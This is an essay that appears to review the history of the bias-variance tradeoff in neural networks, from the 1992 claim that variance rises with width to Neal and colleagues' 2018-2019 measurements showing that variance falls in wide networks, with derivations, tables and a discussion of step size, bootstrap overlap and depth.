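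At least one researcher raised the problem at the time. In *Generalization Error and The Expected Network Complexity*, Ji read Barron's two terms as bias and variance, but wrote that the bound was too loose to be meaningful for networks with many weights per training example. The bound could not explain why large networks trained with a penalty on their weights sometimes did well on new data. Ji instead counted only the hidden units that operate outside the nearly linear middle part of the sigmoid, since a unit with a small enough weight is practically linear. This count can stay low while the number of hidden units rises.

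### What small networks shared with least squares

The case for rising variance doesn't have to rest on bounds, because a small network can behave much like a linear model. Suppose the training data pin the weights down so well that every training set leads to weights close to the same values W*. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W*) + (W − W*) · s(x)

where s(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. This is a linear model with the slopes as features. If the slopes are independent of one another, its variance at the training inputs is again about σ²N/m, with N now the number of weights.

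In *The Effective Number of Parameters*, Moody analysed how expected training error relates to expected test error in nonlinear models such as neural networks. The effective number of parameters can be smaller than the number of weights, for example if a penalty keeps the weights small. Without such a penalty, and with plenty of data for each weight, it was natural to expect every added hidden unit to increase the variance.

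The approximation holds only when there are more examples than weights, and the formula predicts that variance rises with width only if the labels are noisy. The ambiguous sinusoid task of 1992 met both conditions, and the widest networks had more variance than the narrowest. The deterministic sinusoid task had no label noise, so σ² was zero and the formula predicts no variance. Any variance in those networks must have come from the choice of inputs or from training, and the least-squares argument gives no reason to expect it to rise with width.

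Other early experiments also used small data sets. Morgan and Bourlard (1989), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, varied the number of weights on simulated data with controlled noise and on real speech samples. Chauvin (1989), in *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, described a network trained on 63 patterns to distinguish nine phonemes. Both studied performance on new examples, which can show overfitting but does not measure variance itself.

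This derivation doesn't apply to larger models because it uses the inverse (XᵀX)⁻¹, which exists only if the data determine the weights uniquely. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many weight settings fit the training data exactly, just as many high-degree polynomials pass through the same points. In a linear model, the variance at the training inputs also stops growing once the model fits all of the noise.

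In the theoretical part of their paper, Geman and colleagues assumed that only one function in the class fits the data best, and called the possibility of several best fits "only a technical complication". This was fair for their proof, which relies on a guarantee that covers every function the network can represent, so it doesn't matter which of the best fits training finds. But the choice matters a great deal for the variance, which depends on how similar the chosen functions are.

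### Textbooks and rules of thumb

Most students encountered the claim as a statement about models in general. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001) that as a model becomes more complex, "the variance tends to increase and the squared bias tends to decrease". Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) describes "very flexible models having low bias and high variance". *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* cites both books, along with *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, to show how common it is to present the decomposition as a tradeoff.

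The evidence in these books was sound, but it came from models for which the claim is true. Hastie and colleagues derived the variance of nearest neighbours and linear regression, and Goodfellow and colleagues fitted polynomials. Bishop used a linear model with a fixed number of parameters and changed only the strength of the penalty on its weights. None of these demonstrations varied the number of hidden units, but a reader could easily take "complexity" to mean that number because the 1992 paper had already done so.

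Vapnik, who co-invented the VC dimension, wrote in 1999 that to avoid overfitting "one has to construct networks with small VC-dimension". Bousquet and Elisseeff treated the bias-variance tradeoff as too familiar to need details. They opened a 2002 paper on learning theory with it, and added in a footnote that they were deliberately not defining bias and variance precisely and would rely on common intuition.

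For people who built networks, one widely available guide was the list of frequently asked questions for comp.ai.neural-nets, an internet discussion group. Warren Sarle of the software company SAS maintained it. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, wrote that too many hidden units may give a low training error but a high error on new data, "due to overfitting and high variance", and referred readers to Geman and colleagues. (He added elsewhere that the bias-variance dilemma is "not really a dilemma".)

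Some recipes set the number of hidden units from the number of inputs and outputs alone. Sarle called them nonsense because they leave out the amount of data, the noise and the difficulty of the task. He advised training networks of several sizes and comparing their estimated errors on new data. As a rough guide, he suggested that a network with at least 30 training examples per weight is unlikely to overfit much, and that five per weight may be enough for data without noise.

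The least-squares formula explains these numbers. With 30 examples per weight, the variance is σ²/30, about 3% of the noise variance, and without noise, fewer examples are enough. But the guide allows only very small networks. For the 4,000 examples of 784-pixel digits that Belkin and colleagues later used, it would permit 133 weights, while a network with a single hidden unit needs 795.

For conventional optimization methods, Sarle saw "little point" in trying a network with more weights than training examples, since it would probably overfit. Anyone who followed this advice would have compared several sizes without training a network wide enough to test whether the variance keeps rising.

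His advice was completely different for people who stopped training early. He wrote that they should use many hidden units because small networks tend to get stuck at poor solutions, and that "there seems to be no upper limit" on the number of units apart from computer time and memory.

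## Large networks that did not overfit, 1991 to 2017

Sarle's advice to use many hidden units and stop training early agreed with experiments from as early as 1989. In these experiments, networks with far more weights than the theory seemed to allow did about as well as small ones on new data, and sometimes better.

### Digits from bank cheques

Martin and Pittman (1991), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits Using Backpropagation Learning*, found little sign that limiting a network's size helped it read new characters. Their data were 40,000 digits scanned from bank cheques and 8,600 capital letters that over 110 people wrote with a stylus. They had first presented the work at a conference in 1989, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*.

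For the digits, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 50, 170 or 383 units, which had 18,560, 63,080 and 142,103 weights. The training sets ranged from 100 to 35,200 digits, and the test set had another 4,000. Using fewer hidden units did not improve results on new digits or letters. Their best networks misread 4% of the digits, while a person misread 3.4% of the same pictures.

Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight would have required about 1.4 million examples for the largest network to reach 90% accuracy. Martin and Pittman found that about 5,000 were enough. They pointed out that the rule covers the worst case over all possible tasks, and that reading digits is probably much easier than the worst case. They also suggested that gradient descent tries only a tiny share of the functions a network can represent.

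With 5,000 digits there are 50,000 target values, so by the rule of one weight per target value, networks become overparameterized at about 135 hidden units. The comparison included networks both smaller and larger than this. But training usually stopped when the error on the training set was still 2% to 3%, so these networks did not fit their data exactly. The paper reports no overfitting from longer training on large training sets, but gives no figures.

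Geman and colleagues cited the 1991 article only as an example of the hardest character recognition neural networks could do at the time. They didn't mention its finding about network size.

### Teacher networks and faces

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) generated training data with a teacher network that had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. They then trained student networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Even the smallest student had enough hidden units to match the teacher exactly, in principle.

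With 2,000 training points, students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training data and new data, and the same size was best with 20,000 points. In both cases, even the largest students had only 1,101 weights, so none were overparameterized. With 200 points, every student had more weights than points, and 30 hidden units gave the lowest error on new data, though errors were large at every size. Students with fewer hidden units than the teacher had even larger errors.

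None of the student networks reached zero training error, although all could have. Lawrence and colleagues thought that extra hidden units made gradient descent less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. They expected the advantage of larger networks to disappear if the smaller ones could be trained perfectly.

They also trained networks to recognize ten people from photographs, with five photographs of each person for training and five for testing. The networks had 6 to 14 hidden units. The largest had 18,210 weights, 364 times the number of training photographs, and it made the fewest mistakes on the test photographs. Training all the networks for twice as long changed little.

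Each photograph has ten target values, one per person, so there were 500 values to fit. Even the smallest network had 7,810 weights, more than 15 times the number of values. The experiment therefore compared only heavily overparameterized networks and provides no evidence about what happens near the interpolation threshold.

Large networks did not always do well in this period. Lawrence and colleagues cited work from the same year in which Müller and colleagues found strong overfitting in networks with up to 256 weights when there were few training examples. Lawrence and colleagues also did not present their own results as evidence against the 1992 claim. When discussing the averaging of several networks, they repeated that reducing bias "generally increases the variance and vice versa".

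### Polynomials and networks on the same points

The comparison with polynomials had helped make overfitting in large networks seem inevitable. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles fitted polynomials and neural networks to the same data. They computed y = sin(x/3) at each integer x from 0 to 20 and added random noise between −0.25 and 0.25 to each of the 21 values.

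A polynomial of degree 10 fitted the curve well, but one of degree 20, which has 21 parameters and can pass through every point, swung widely between the points. A network with one hidden unit was too simple, but networks with 2, 10 and 50 hidden units all gave good fits, even though the largest had 151 weights, about seven times the number of points. These networks were trained to completion, so early stopping can't explain the result.

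They then tested networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven harder problems, including pronouncing English text, controlling a robot arm and steering a car. They kept the training sets to between 100 and 1,000 examples so that the networks could overfit. On three of the seven problems, the largest networks did worse on new data than smaller ones, but the difference was so small that many training runs were needed to establish it statistically. Using a network that was slightly too small generally did more harm than using one that was far too large.

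One of the two explanations Caruana and colleagues offered is that overfitting can be local. They made a curve that varied slowly in its left half and quickly in its right half. A polynomial of degree 6 fitted the left half well but was too simple for the right half, and polynomials of high enough degree for the right half overfitted the left. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves without much overfitting.

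This depended on the training method. Conjugate gradient, which is faster than ordinary gradient descent, reached a lower training error on the same problem but overfitted significantly. The number of hidden units was the same, so it can't by itself determine how much a network overfits.

Their other explanation is that large networks pass through the solutions of smaller ones during training. They saved the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task and compared their outputs with those of an 800-unit network as it trained. The large network's outputs were first closest to those of the 10-unit network, then to those of the 25-unit network, and so on. If training stops at the right moment, the large network will behave much like a smaller network of about the best size.

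They argued that training starts with small weights and needs many updates to produce large ones, so the network represents simple functions first. This is a good explanation of why excess hidden units do little harm with early stopping, but it doesn't show how variance would change with width if the networks were trained to the end.

### The size of the weights

If training keeps the weights small, a bound based on the number of weights may use the wrong quantity. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, proved a bound that depends on their magnitudes instead.

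Suppose a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units has to choose between two classes, with targets −1 and 1. Let A be a limit on the sum of the magnitudes of its output weights, n the number of inputs and m the number of training examples. We count a training example as clearly correct if the output has the right sign and is at least γ away from zero. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, with high probability,

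true error rate ≤ share of training examples not clearly correct + (A/γ)√(n/m)

The number of hidden units does not appear in this bound, so if A and γ are fixed, the bound is the same for 100 hidden units as for a million.

A random selection of hidden units shows how this is possible. Suppose that every hidden unit gives a value between −1 and 1. Pick k units at random, with probabilities proportional to the magnitudes of their output weights, and give each one an output weight of A/k with its original sign. On average over such selections, the smaller network has the same output as the full one, and the expected squared difference between them is at most

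A²/k

If A is 5 and k is 2,500, this is 0.01, however many hidden units the full network has. A network with a few thousand hidden units can therefore do almost everything that a very wide network with a small total output weight can do. Bartlett used a result of this kind in the proof.

The bound helps only if A stays small as the network grows. If every output weight had a magnitude of 0.1, A would be 10 with 100 hidden units and 1,000 with 10,000. Bartlett's theorem doesn't guarantee that training will keep A small, but it supports using weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights) and early stopping, which both tend to keep weights small. Caruana and colleagues found that backpropagation typically led to smaller weights than conjugate gradient, which fits the difference in overfitting they saw.

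Like the older bounds, this one is only an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that variance falls with width. But it removed a reason for thinking that variance had to rise. Researchers still use the size of the weights as a measure of complexity.

### Infinitely many hidden units

Radford Neal (not the Brady Neal of the 2019 thesis) went further in 1994 and argued that there was no need to limit a network's size. His networks were Bayesian. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, rather than looking for one good set of weights. It then raises the probability of the weights that fit the training data well. Its prediction is the average output over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its probability.

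The prior has to change with the width of the network. Take a network whose output is the sum of aⱼhⱼ over H hidden units, and draw each output weight aⱼ independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance v. Before the network has seen any data, its output at a given input varies over these random draws with a variance of

H · v · (average of h²)

This is the variance of the outputs over random weights, not over training sets. If v is the same at every width, this variance is 100 times as large for a network with 10,000 hidden units as for one with 100. If v = ω²/H for some constant ω, the H cancels and the variance is the same at every width.

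As H goes to infinity, the outputs at any set of inputs then follow a joint normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived the formulas for making predictions with it, for certain priors and types of hidden unit.

As Bayesian networks get wider, their predictions should approach those of the infinite network, which has a fixed bias and variance. Their variance therefore can't grow without limit, although it could still rise towards its final value. The argument is also about an average over many weight settings, while the 1992 claim was about single networks trained by gradient descent.

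### Wider networks after a perfect fit

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained single networks to convergence, without early stopping or weight decay. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and reduced all the images to 100 pixels. Each network had one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

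On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero error on 50,000 training examples. Test error kept falling as the number of hidden units grew beyond 32, and it did not rise again even when the networks had more weights than training examples. By the usual reasoning, the wider networks should only have overfitted more, since they could not classify the training data any better. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

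A network with 32 hidden units, 100 inputs and ten outputs has only about 3,500 weights. By the rule of one weight per target value, matching every target value exactly for 50,000 digits would need about 500,000 weights. Zero classification error is much easier to achieve, because it only requires the correct class to have the highest output.

One possible explanation was that wider networks could represent the true function better. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced all the labels in the data with its predictions. Any network at least as wide could then represent the labels perfectly. They trained networks of different widths on 2,000 of these examples, and test error kept falling as width increased, even after training error had reached zero. The same happened when they gave 5% of the examples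 random labels.

This is much like the teacher-student experiment of Lawrence and colleagues, except that here the smaller networks did reach zero training error. Lawrence and colleagues had expected larger networks to lose their advantage in that case, but the larger networks kept it. Easier training is therefore not enough to explain the advantage, at least if we measure the success of training by training error.

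Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small norm, meaning small weights overall, even though the training objective contains no penalty for large weights. Most solutions that fit the training data would do badly on new data, but gradient descent does not pick among them at random. A wider network may also have solutions with a smaller norm than any a narrow network has.

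They proved a related result for networks with one output and explicit weight decay. Let u be the list of weights into a hidden unit and v the weight out of it. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output of the network unchanged, because the unit is rectified linear. The best balance between the two minimizes the penalty:

½(|u|² + v²) ≥ |u||v|

The two sides are equal when |u| = |v|, so weight decay amounts to a penalty on the sum of |u||v| over all hidden units. Under this penalty, a network with more hidden units than training examples can do exactly as well as an infinitely wide one. The claim that gradient descent without weight decay behaves similarly was a conjecture.

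### Random labels

Large trained networks might still have been simpler than they looked, with little real capacity to overfit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. Because random labels have no relation to the images, a network can fit them only by memorizing them.

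They trained several kinds of network on the true labels and on random labels. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. These results are without weight decay or artificially altered copies of the images:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
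| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

A network trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the objection. If the networks in effect chose from a small set of simple functions, they should have failed to fit random labels and had a high training error. The result also makes many older bounds useless here. Zhang and colleagues noted that Rademacher complexity, a common measure of capacity, is defined by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so a bound based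 on it allows almost any error. They added that Bartlett's bound does not cover their networks, which used rectified linear units.

We can use their numbers to compare the variance in the two cases. Count each answer of the small Inception network as a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for the other nine. If the random labels are drawn afresh for each run, every class is equally likely to be chosen for a given test image, so the average answer is 0.1 for each class. The variance is then

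0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9

With true labels, a wrong answer has a squared error of 2 and a right one has zero. The network is wrong 14.25% of the time, so its average squared error is about 0.285. Variance is part of that error, so it can't be larger. The same network therefore has at least three times as much variance with random labels as with true ones, so its size alone can't determine its variance.

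Zhang and colleagues showed that very large networks could do well on new data, but they did not vary the width of the networks step by step, so they did not show whether narrower or wider versions would have had more variance.

### Falling test error with rising variance

None of these experiments measured variance at different widths, and test error can't take its place, as boosting shows. Each round of boosting fits a new weak predictor to the errors that remain. Suppose that the prediction starts at zero and each round removes half of the remaining distance to a noisy target y = g + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². After r rounds the prediction is (1 − 1/2ʳ)y, so

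bias = g²/4ʳ

variance = σ²(1 − 1/2ʳ)²

If g is 10 and σ² is 1, the results are:

| Rounds | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0.56 | 6.81 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance rises in every round and ends up four times as high as it started. But the total error falls steeply until the seventh round and then rises by only about 1%, which would be hard to detect in an experiment. On a graph, the error would look as if it falls and then levels off.

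In Bühlmann and Yu's result for boosting, bias likewise shrinks exponentially, and variance grows by exponentially smaller amounts. Brady Neal emphasizes that this is still a tradeoff between bias and variance, but a much milder one than the traditional kind.

The falling curves of Neyshabur and colleagues could in principle have had the same cause, and their relabelled data do not exclude it. Relabelling ensured that the best network of each width was perfect, but bias depends on the average of the networks that training produces, and that average could still have been improving. Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers, which does not split into bias and variance. A network's outputs can vary more from run to run without changing its answers, as long as the correct class keeps the highest output.

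These results were evidence against the U-shape, at least for the tasks and widths that the researchers had tried. They also made it unlikely that variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of weights, as it does in least squares with fewer parameters than examples. Under squared error, variance can't exceed the total error, so it can't grow without limit while the total error levels off. It could still rise slowly towards a ceiling, or fall. To find out which, researchers had to train many networks at each width and measure bias and variance separately, as Neal and colleagues did in 2018.

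## The first direct measurements in wide networks, 2018 and 2019

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Brady Neal and six colleagues in Montreal measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer, as Geman and colleagues had done, but with far more hidden units. They made the layer as wide as their computers' memory allowed, to look for a width at which variance would start to rise.

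### The experiments

Four of their five data sets contain images to classify: the MNIST digits, a sample of 100 MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The fifth is a curve-fitting problem with 80 noisy points from a sine wave.

They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. They also used momentum, which adds 0.9 times the previous change in the weights to the new one. The settings for the pictures were:

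| Data | Step size | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 0.1 | 500 |
| MNIST, 100 digits | tuned for each width | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 150 |
| SVHN | 0.005 | 150 |

On MNIST, training generally went on long after the network classified every training example correctly.

They used no weight decay, no dropout (switching off random hidden units during training) and no data augmentation (adding altered copies of the pictures). Any of these might reduce the variance of a wide network, so using them would have made a fall in variance harder to interpret.

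They estimated bias and variance from 50 bootstrap training sets at each width and gave 99% confidence intervals for both.

The paper also connects squared error with the share of wrong answers, in a short proof. Suppose the network's outputs are probabilities that add up to one. If its answer is wrong, another class has a higher probability than the correct one, so the correct class has less than ½. Its output is then more than ½ away from the target of 1, and the squared error on that picture is more than ¼. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the average squared error is therefore at least p/4, which means

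share of wrong answers ≤ 4 × (noise + bias + variance)

If the average squared error is 0.02, for example, at most 8% of the answers are wrong. But a network can have a larger squared error and still give the right answers.

### Variance fell in the widest networks

On the full MNIST data, bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, whether training stopped early or ran to the end. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Some of their graphs have a hump in variance at small widths, but they focused on the overparameterized networks beyond it.

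The networks may still not have been wide enough to show a rise in variance. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote that variance on the full data would probably eventually rise if they could train much larger networks. They couldn't, so they made the data set smaller instead.

Each hidden unit adds 795 weights, and a sample of 100 digits has 1,000 target values, so a network with only two hidden units has more weights than targets. With 1,000 hidden units, it has about 795 weights per target. To reach the same ratio on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, a network would need 600,000 hidden units and 477 million weights.

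Even with 100 training digits, both variance and test error fell as width increased. This result depends on how the researchers chose the step size, but it makes it much less likely that the rise in variance claimed in 1992 would appear just beyond the widths they could reach on the full data. It doesn't rule out a rise at even greater widths.

In his thesis, Neal extends the conclusion to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. He and Ioannis Mitliagkas had found that wider networks seemed to perform better there too, and he infers that very wide networks need not have high variance. This is weaker evidence than the measurements on pictures, because performance can improve while variance rises, as Neal points out about boosting.

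### Sampling variance and optimization variance

Two networks can differ because they were trained on different examples or because they started from different weights. The researchers split the variance into a part from each source to find out which part was shrinking.

Fix one training set, and let q be the average prediction at an input over all the random starting weights (and any other randomness in training). As before, f is the prediction of a single network and m is the average over everything, so m is also the average of q over training sets. Then

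f − m = (f − q) + (q − m)

We square both sides and average. For any one training set q − m is a constant, and f − q averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes just as it did in the decomposition of the error:

variance = average of (f − q)² + average of (q − m)²

The first term, the optimization variance, is the variance among networks trained on the same data, averaged over training sets. The second term, the sampling variance, is how much the average network varies across training sets. This identity is the law of total variance.

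Suppose there are two training sets and two possible starts. Networks trained on the first set predict 1 and 3, and networks trained on the second predict 5 and 7. The averages q are 2 and 6, and m is 4. Each prediction is 1 away from the average for its own training set, so the optimization variance is 1. The two averages are each 2 away from m, so the sampling variance is 4. The total is 5, which matches the variance computed directly from the four predictions, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4.

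Estimating the two parts takes more networks than estimating the total, because each training set needs several random starts. The researchers used ten training sets with ten starts each, for a total of 100 networks at every width.

They found that optimization variance falls as width grows, while sampling variance rises slowly and levels off once the networks are sufficiently overparameterized. Total variance falls because the drop in optimization variance is larger than the rise in sampling variance. An earlier version of the paper described sampling variance as "roughly constant" with width, but the final version reports the slow rise.

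The 2019 workshop version of *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* reports that optimization variance is significant in networks with too few weights to fit the data. In overparameterized networks, total variance is much lower, and most of it is sampling variance.

The researchers measured optimization variance on test inputs and found that it falls as networks get wider. This doesn't follow simply from wide networks being easier to train. Networks that fit the training data exactly must agree at the training inputs, whatever weights they started from, but they can still disagree at new ones. The agreement of wide networks on test inputs is therefore more surprising than their agreement on training inputs.

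The slow rise in sampling variance is harder to measure. With only ten starts per training set, the average prediction for each set still depends partly on the random starting weights, which adds a tenth of the optimization variance to a simple estimate of the sampling variance. Suppose the true sampling variance is 1 at two widths, and the optimization variance is 5 in the narrow network and 0.5 in the wide one. The simple estimates would be 1.5 and 1.05, so the sampling variance would seem to fall with width even though it stayed the same. Unless the researchers subtracted this extra part, the true rise with width may be somewhat steeper than the one they reported.

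A small trend is also hard to detect with only ten training sets. Averaging over thousands of test inputs doesn't fully make up for this, because the predictions at every input come from networks trained on the same ten sets. I therefore trust the fall in total variance more than the exact shape of the sampling variance curve.

### Which variance the 1992 claim was about

Geman and colleagues defined variance as an average over training sets, and their notation treats the network's output as a function of its training data. Taken literally, this is sampling variance. But in their experiments each network also started from its own random weights, so their graphs show sampling variance and initialization variance combined.

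If the 1992 claim is about the total variance measured in 1992, the new results contradict it for wide networks, where total variance falls. The claim holds up slightly better if it is about sampling variance, which rises with the number of hidden units, but slowly and only up to a point. Beyond that point, widening the network can keep reducing bias without increasing sampling variance.

A defender of the 1992 claim has good reason to prefer the second reading. The older methods behind the expectation, such as nearest neighbours and least squares, have no random starting weights, so all their variance is sampling variance. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* describes sampling variance as the analogue of ordinary variance in simpler models. On this reading, the researchers found that the classical kind of variance stops rising in wide networks, not that it falls.

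That still differs greatly from the least-squares formula, in which each added parameter raises the variance by the same amount until there are as many parameters as examples. Also, anyone who trains and uses a single network gets the total variance, including the part from the starting weights.

The distinction matters when averaging several networks. Averaging the predictions of K networks that share a training set but are initialized independently divides the optimization variance by K and doesn't change the sampling variance. With K = 100, little optimization variance remains at any width. Based on these measurements, the variance of such an average should rise slightly as the networks get wider and then level off, so the fall in variance with width would mostly disappear.

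### A hundred curves through a noisy sine wave

The curve-fitting problem has one input and one output, so we can plot what each network learned. The researchers trained 100 networks at each of twelve widths, from 5 to 10,000 hidden units, and drew all 100 curves for each width on the same plot.

The curves differ a great deal from one network to the next at 15 hidden units, less at 1,000, and less still at 10,000. The researchers looked for wild swings in the wide networks' curves and did not find them, though popular explanations of overfitting often show a complex model as a line that swings wildly to pass through every point.

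A network with one input, H hidden units and one output has 3H + 1 weights. The networks with 15 hidden units had 46 weights for 80 data points, and those with 10,000 had 30,001, or about 375 per point. By the rule of one weight per target value, the networks become overparameterized at about 27 hidden units. The three widths fall on both sides of that point, so the plots compare networks that were probably too small to fit the data exactly with networks far larger than necessary.

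The sine-wave experiment is also the fairest test of the least-squares argument, which depends on noise in the targets. MNIST has few wrong labels, but every sine-wave training set had noise, and the total variance still fell with width.

Classical measures of complexity depend on the set of all functions that a network can represent. To make sense of such results, the researchers suggested considering only the functions that training has at least some small probability ε of producing, given the kind of data and the random starts. This smaller set can shrink while the full set grows. The 10,000-unit networks can represent every curve that the 15-unit networks can, including the wild ones, but training hardly ever produces the wild ones.

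### The step size

The most serious objection comes from the researchers' own appendix. When they repeated the experiment on 100 digits with a step size of 0.01 for every width, variance fell at first and then rose again in the widest networks. The later rise is consistent with the 1992 claim.

In the main experiment they had chosen a separate step size for each width. They tried random values, trained for 1,000 passes with each, and kept the one that did best on a validation set (examples held back from training). They then trained the final networks for 10,000 passes, and variance fell as width increased.

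They argued that a fixed step size of 0.01 is good for some widths and bad for others, so the rise on the right side of the U may come from training wide networks badly. They cited earlier work in which the best step size depended on the random noise in stochastic gradient descent, which differs between networks of different sizes. An experimenter has to hold something constant as the width changes, and they preferred to keep each network's step size equally close to its best value. They also stated a limit of the result: "we are not claiming that variance decreases with width regardless of step size".

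Simple arithmetic supports them on the main point. Take a single training example with target y and a network whose output is a weighted sum of its hidden values, f = c + Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ. The slope of the squared error with respect to the output weight aⱼ is 2(f − y)hⱼ. If a step of gradient descent changes only the output weights, the output changes by

−2ε(f − y) Σⱼ hⱼ²

The sum has one term for each hidden unit, so it grows in proportion to the width. Suppose hⱼ² is 0.25 on average and ε is 0.01. With 100 hidden units, the sum is 25 and the step removes half of the error. With 1,000 hidden units, the sum is 250 and the step overshoots, leaving an error four times as large in the opposite direction. Real training is more complicated, but a step size that is moderate for one network can be far too large for another.

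The results on large data sets are better evidence against the objection than either argument. On the full MNIST data, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the researchers used one step size for all widths, and variance still fell. They found that networks trained on more data are less sensitive to step size. They also cited Park and colleagues, who found that the best step size stays about the same as width increases, provided the networks are not too large. The objection therefore applies mainly to the experiment with 100 digits. But that experiment had the most weights per example, so it was the one meant to rule out a rise in variance at greater widths.

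Choosing the step size with the lowest validation error tends to keep variance down, because that error includes variance. This happens at every width, so it would produce a falling curve only if it reduced variance more in wide networks than in narrow ones. The U-shaped curve suggests that it reduced variance a lot in the widest networks.

The tuned experiment shows that wide networks need not have high variance, since at some settings they have less than narrower ones. But the fixed-step experiment shows that variance doesn't always fall when someone adds hidden units and changes nothing else. The tuning is hardly grounds for defending the 1992 paper's claim, because that paper also tuned the number of training steps for each width in its digit experiments.

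The researchers also tried two other training methods on the 100 digits, and variance fell with width under both. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples at every step, so the choice of batches adds no randomness. LBFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes are changing, and often reaches a low training error in fewer steps.

Variance also fell without random batches, so the fall must have another cause. This rules out the popular explanation that variance falls because the random batches of stochastic gradient descent steer a network towards solutions that work well on new data, although they may still have that effect. With full batches, the starting weights are the only remaining source of optimization variance, so the researchers concentrated on them when they looked for an explanation. The two checks don't settle the argument about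 step sizes, since full-batch gradient descent needs a step size too.

### Overlapping training sets and imperfect targets

The bootstrap training sets overlap a good deal. A sample of 100 drawn with replacement from a set of 100 contains about 63 different examples on average, and any two such samples share about 40 of the original examples. Networks trained on so much common data could look more alike than they should.

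The size of this problem depends on the method. Consider the simplest possible predictor, the average of the training targets, and let the targets have variance σ². With m fresh examples each time, the variance of this average is σ²/m. With bootstrap samples it comes out, on average, as

(1 − 1/m) σ²/m

which is only 1% too low when m is 100. The repeated examples add about as much variation as the overlap takes away. In 1992, Geman's group drew 200 digits from 600 without replacement. The same calculation for their sampling method gives (1 − 200/600)σ²/200, which is a third too low. The newer design is therefore better in this respect, even though its training sets have more examples in common.

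The correction works for an average, but it may fail for a neural network that fits its data exactly. Such a network gains little from a repeated example, so a bootstrap sample of 100 digits acts more like a sample of 63. A narrow network that can't fit everything will still give extra weight to the repeated examples. The bootstrap could therefore distort the variance differently at different widths, and I don't see how to tell by how much from these experiments. Yang and colleagues provide the best reassurance, because their training sets did not overlap within a split and they also found that variance falls in wide networks.

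The other compromise, using test labels in place of the best possible predictions, affects only the bias. The variance formula doesn't include the target, so the substitution doesn't affect the main finding. The researchers saw the same trends on the sine wave, where the true curve is known.

### Depth

The results were closer to the traditional view when networks were made deeper instead of wider. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* kept the width at 100 hidden units per layer and trained networks with up to 200 layers. All of them reached zero training error, and training stopped at the same small loss for each, so that deeper networks would not differ just because they fit the data less closely.

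Very deep networks are hard to train because the effects of the layers multiply. If every layer shrinks a small change in its input by 10%, the change is about a billion times smaller after 200 layers. If every layer enlarges it by 10%, it becomes about 190 million times larger. In either case the slopes that gradient descent relies on become useless. A rise in variance with depth could then be a symptom of bad training, so the researchers tried three kinds of network:

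- **Plain networks** took very long to train beyond 20 layers. Variance rose roughly in a straight line with depth, but bias did not fall steadily, and test error was lowest with only three layers.
- **Networks with skip connections** add the input of a layer to the output of a later one, so that signals can bypass the layers between. Test error was lowest at 21 layers. Accuracy still varied by more than 1% between 25 and 100 layers, and bias again failed to fall steadily.
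- **Networks with a special initialization** start from weights for which a small change in the input produces an equally large change in the output, whatever its direction. This property is known as dynamical isometry.

The researchers considered the third kind the fairest test. It was the only one in which bias fell steadily with depth. Variance rose slowly, and test error grew by only about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers. However, the method does not work with rectified linear units, so the researchers used an S-shaped activation function instead. Their best network of this kind was about 0.4% less accurate than the best one with skip connections.

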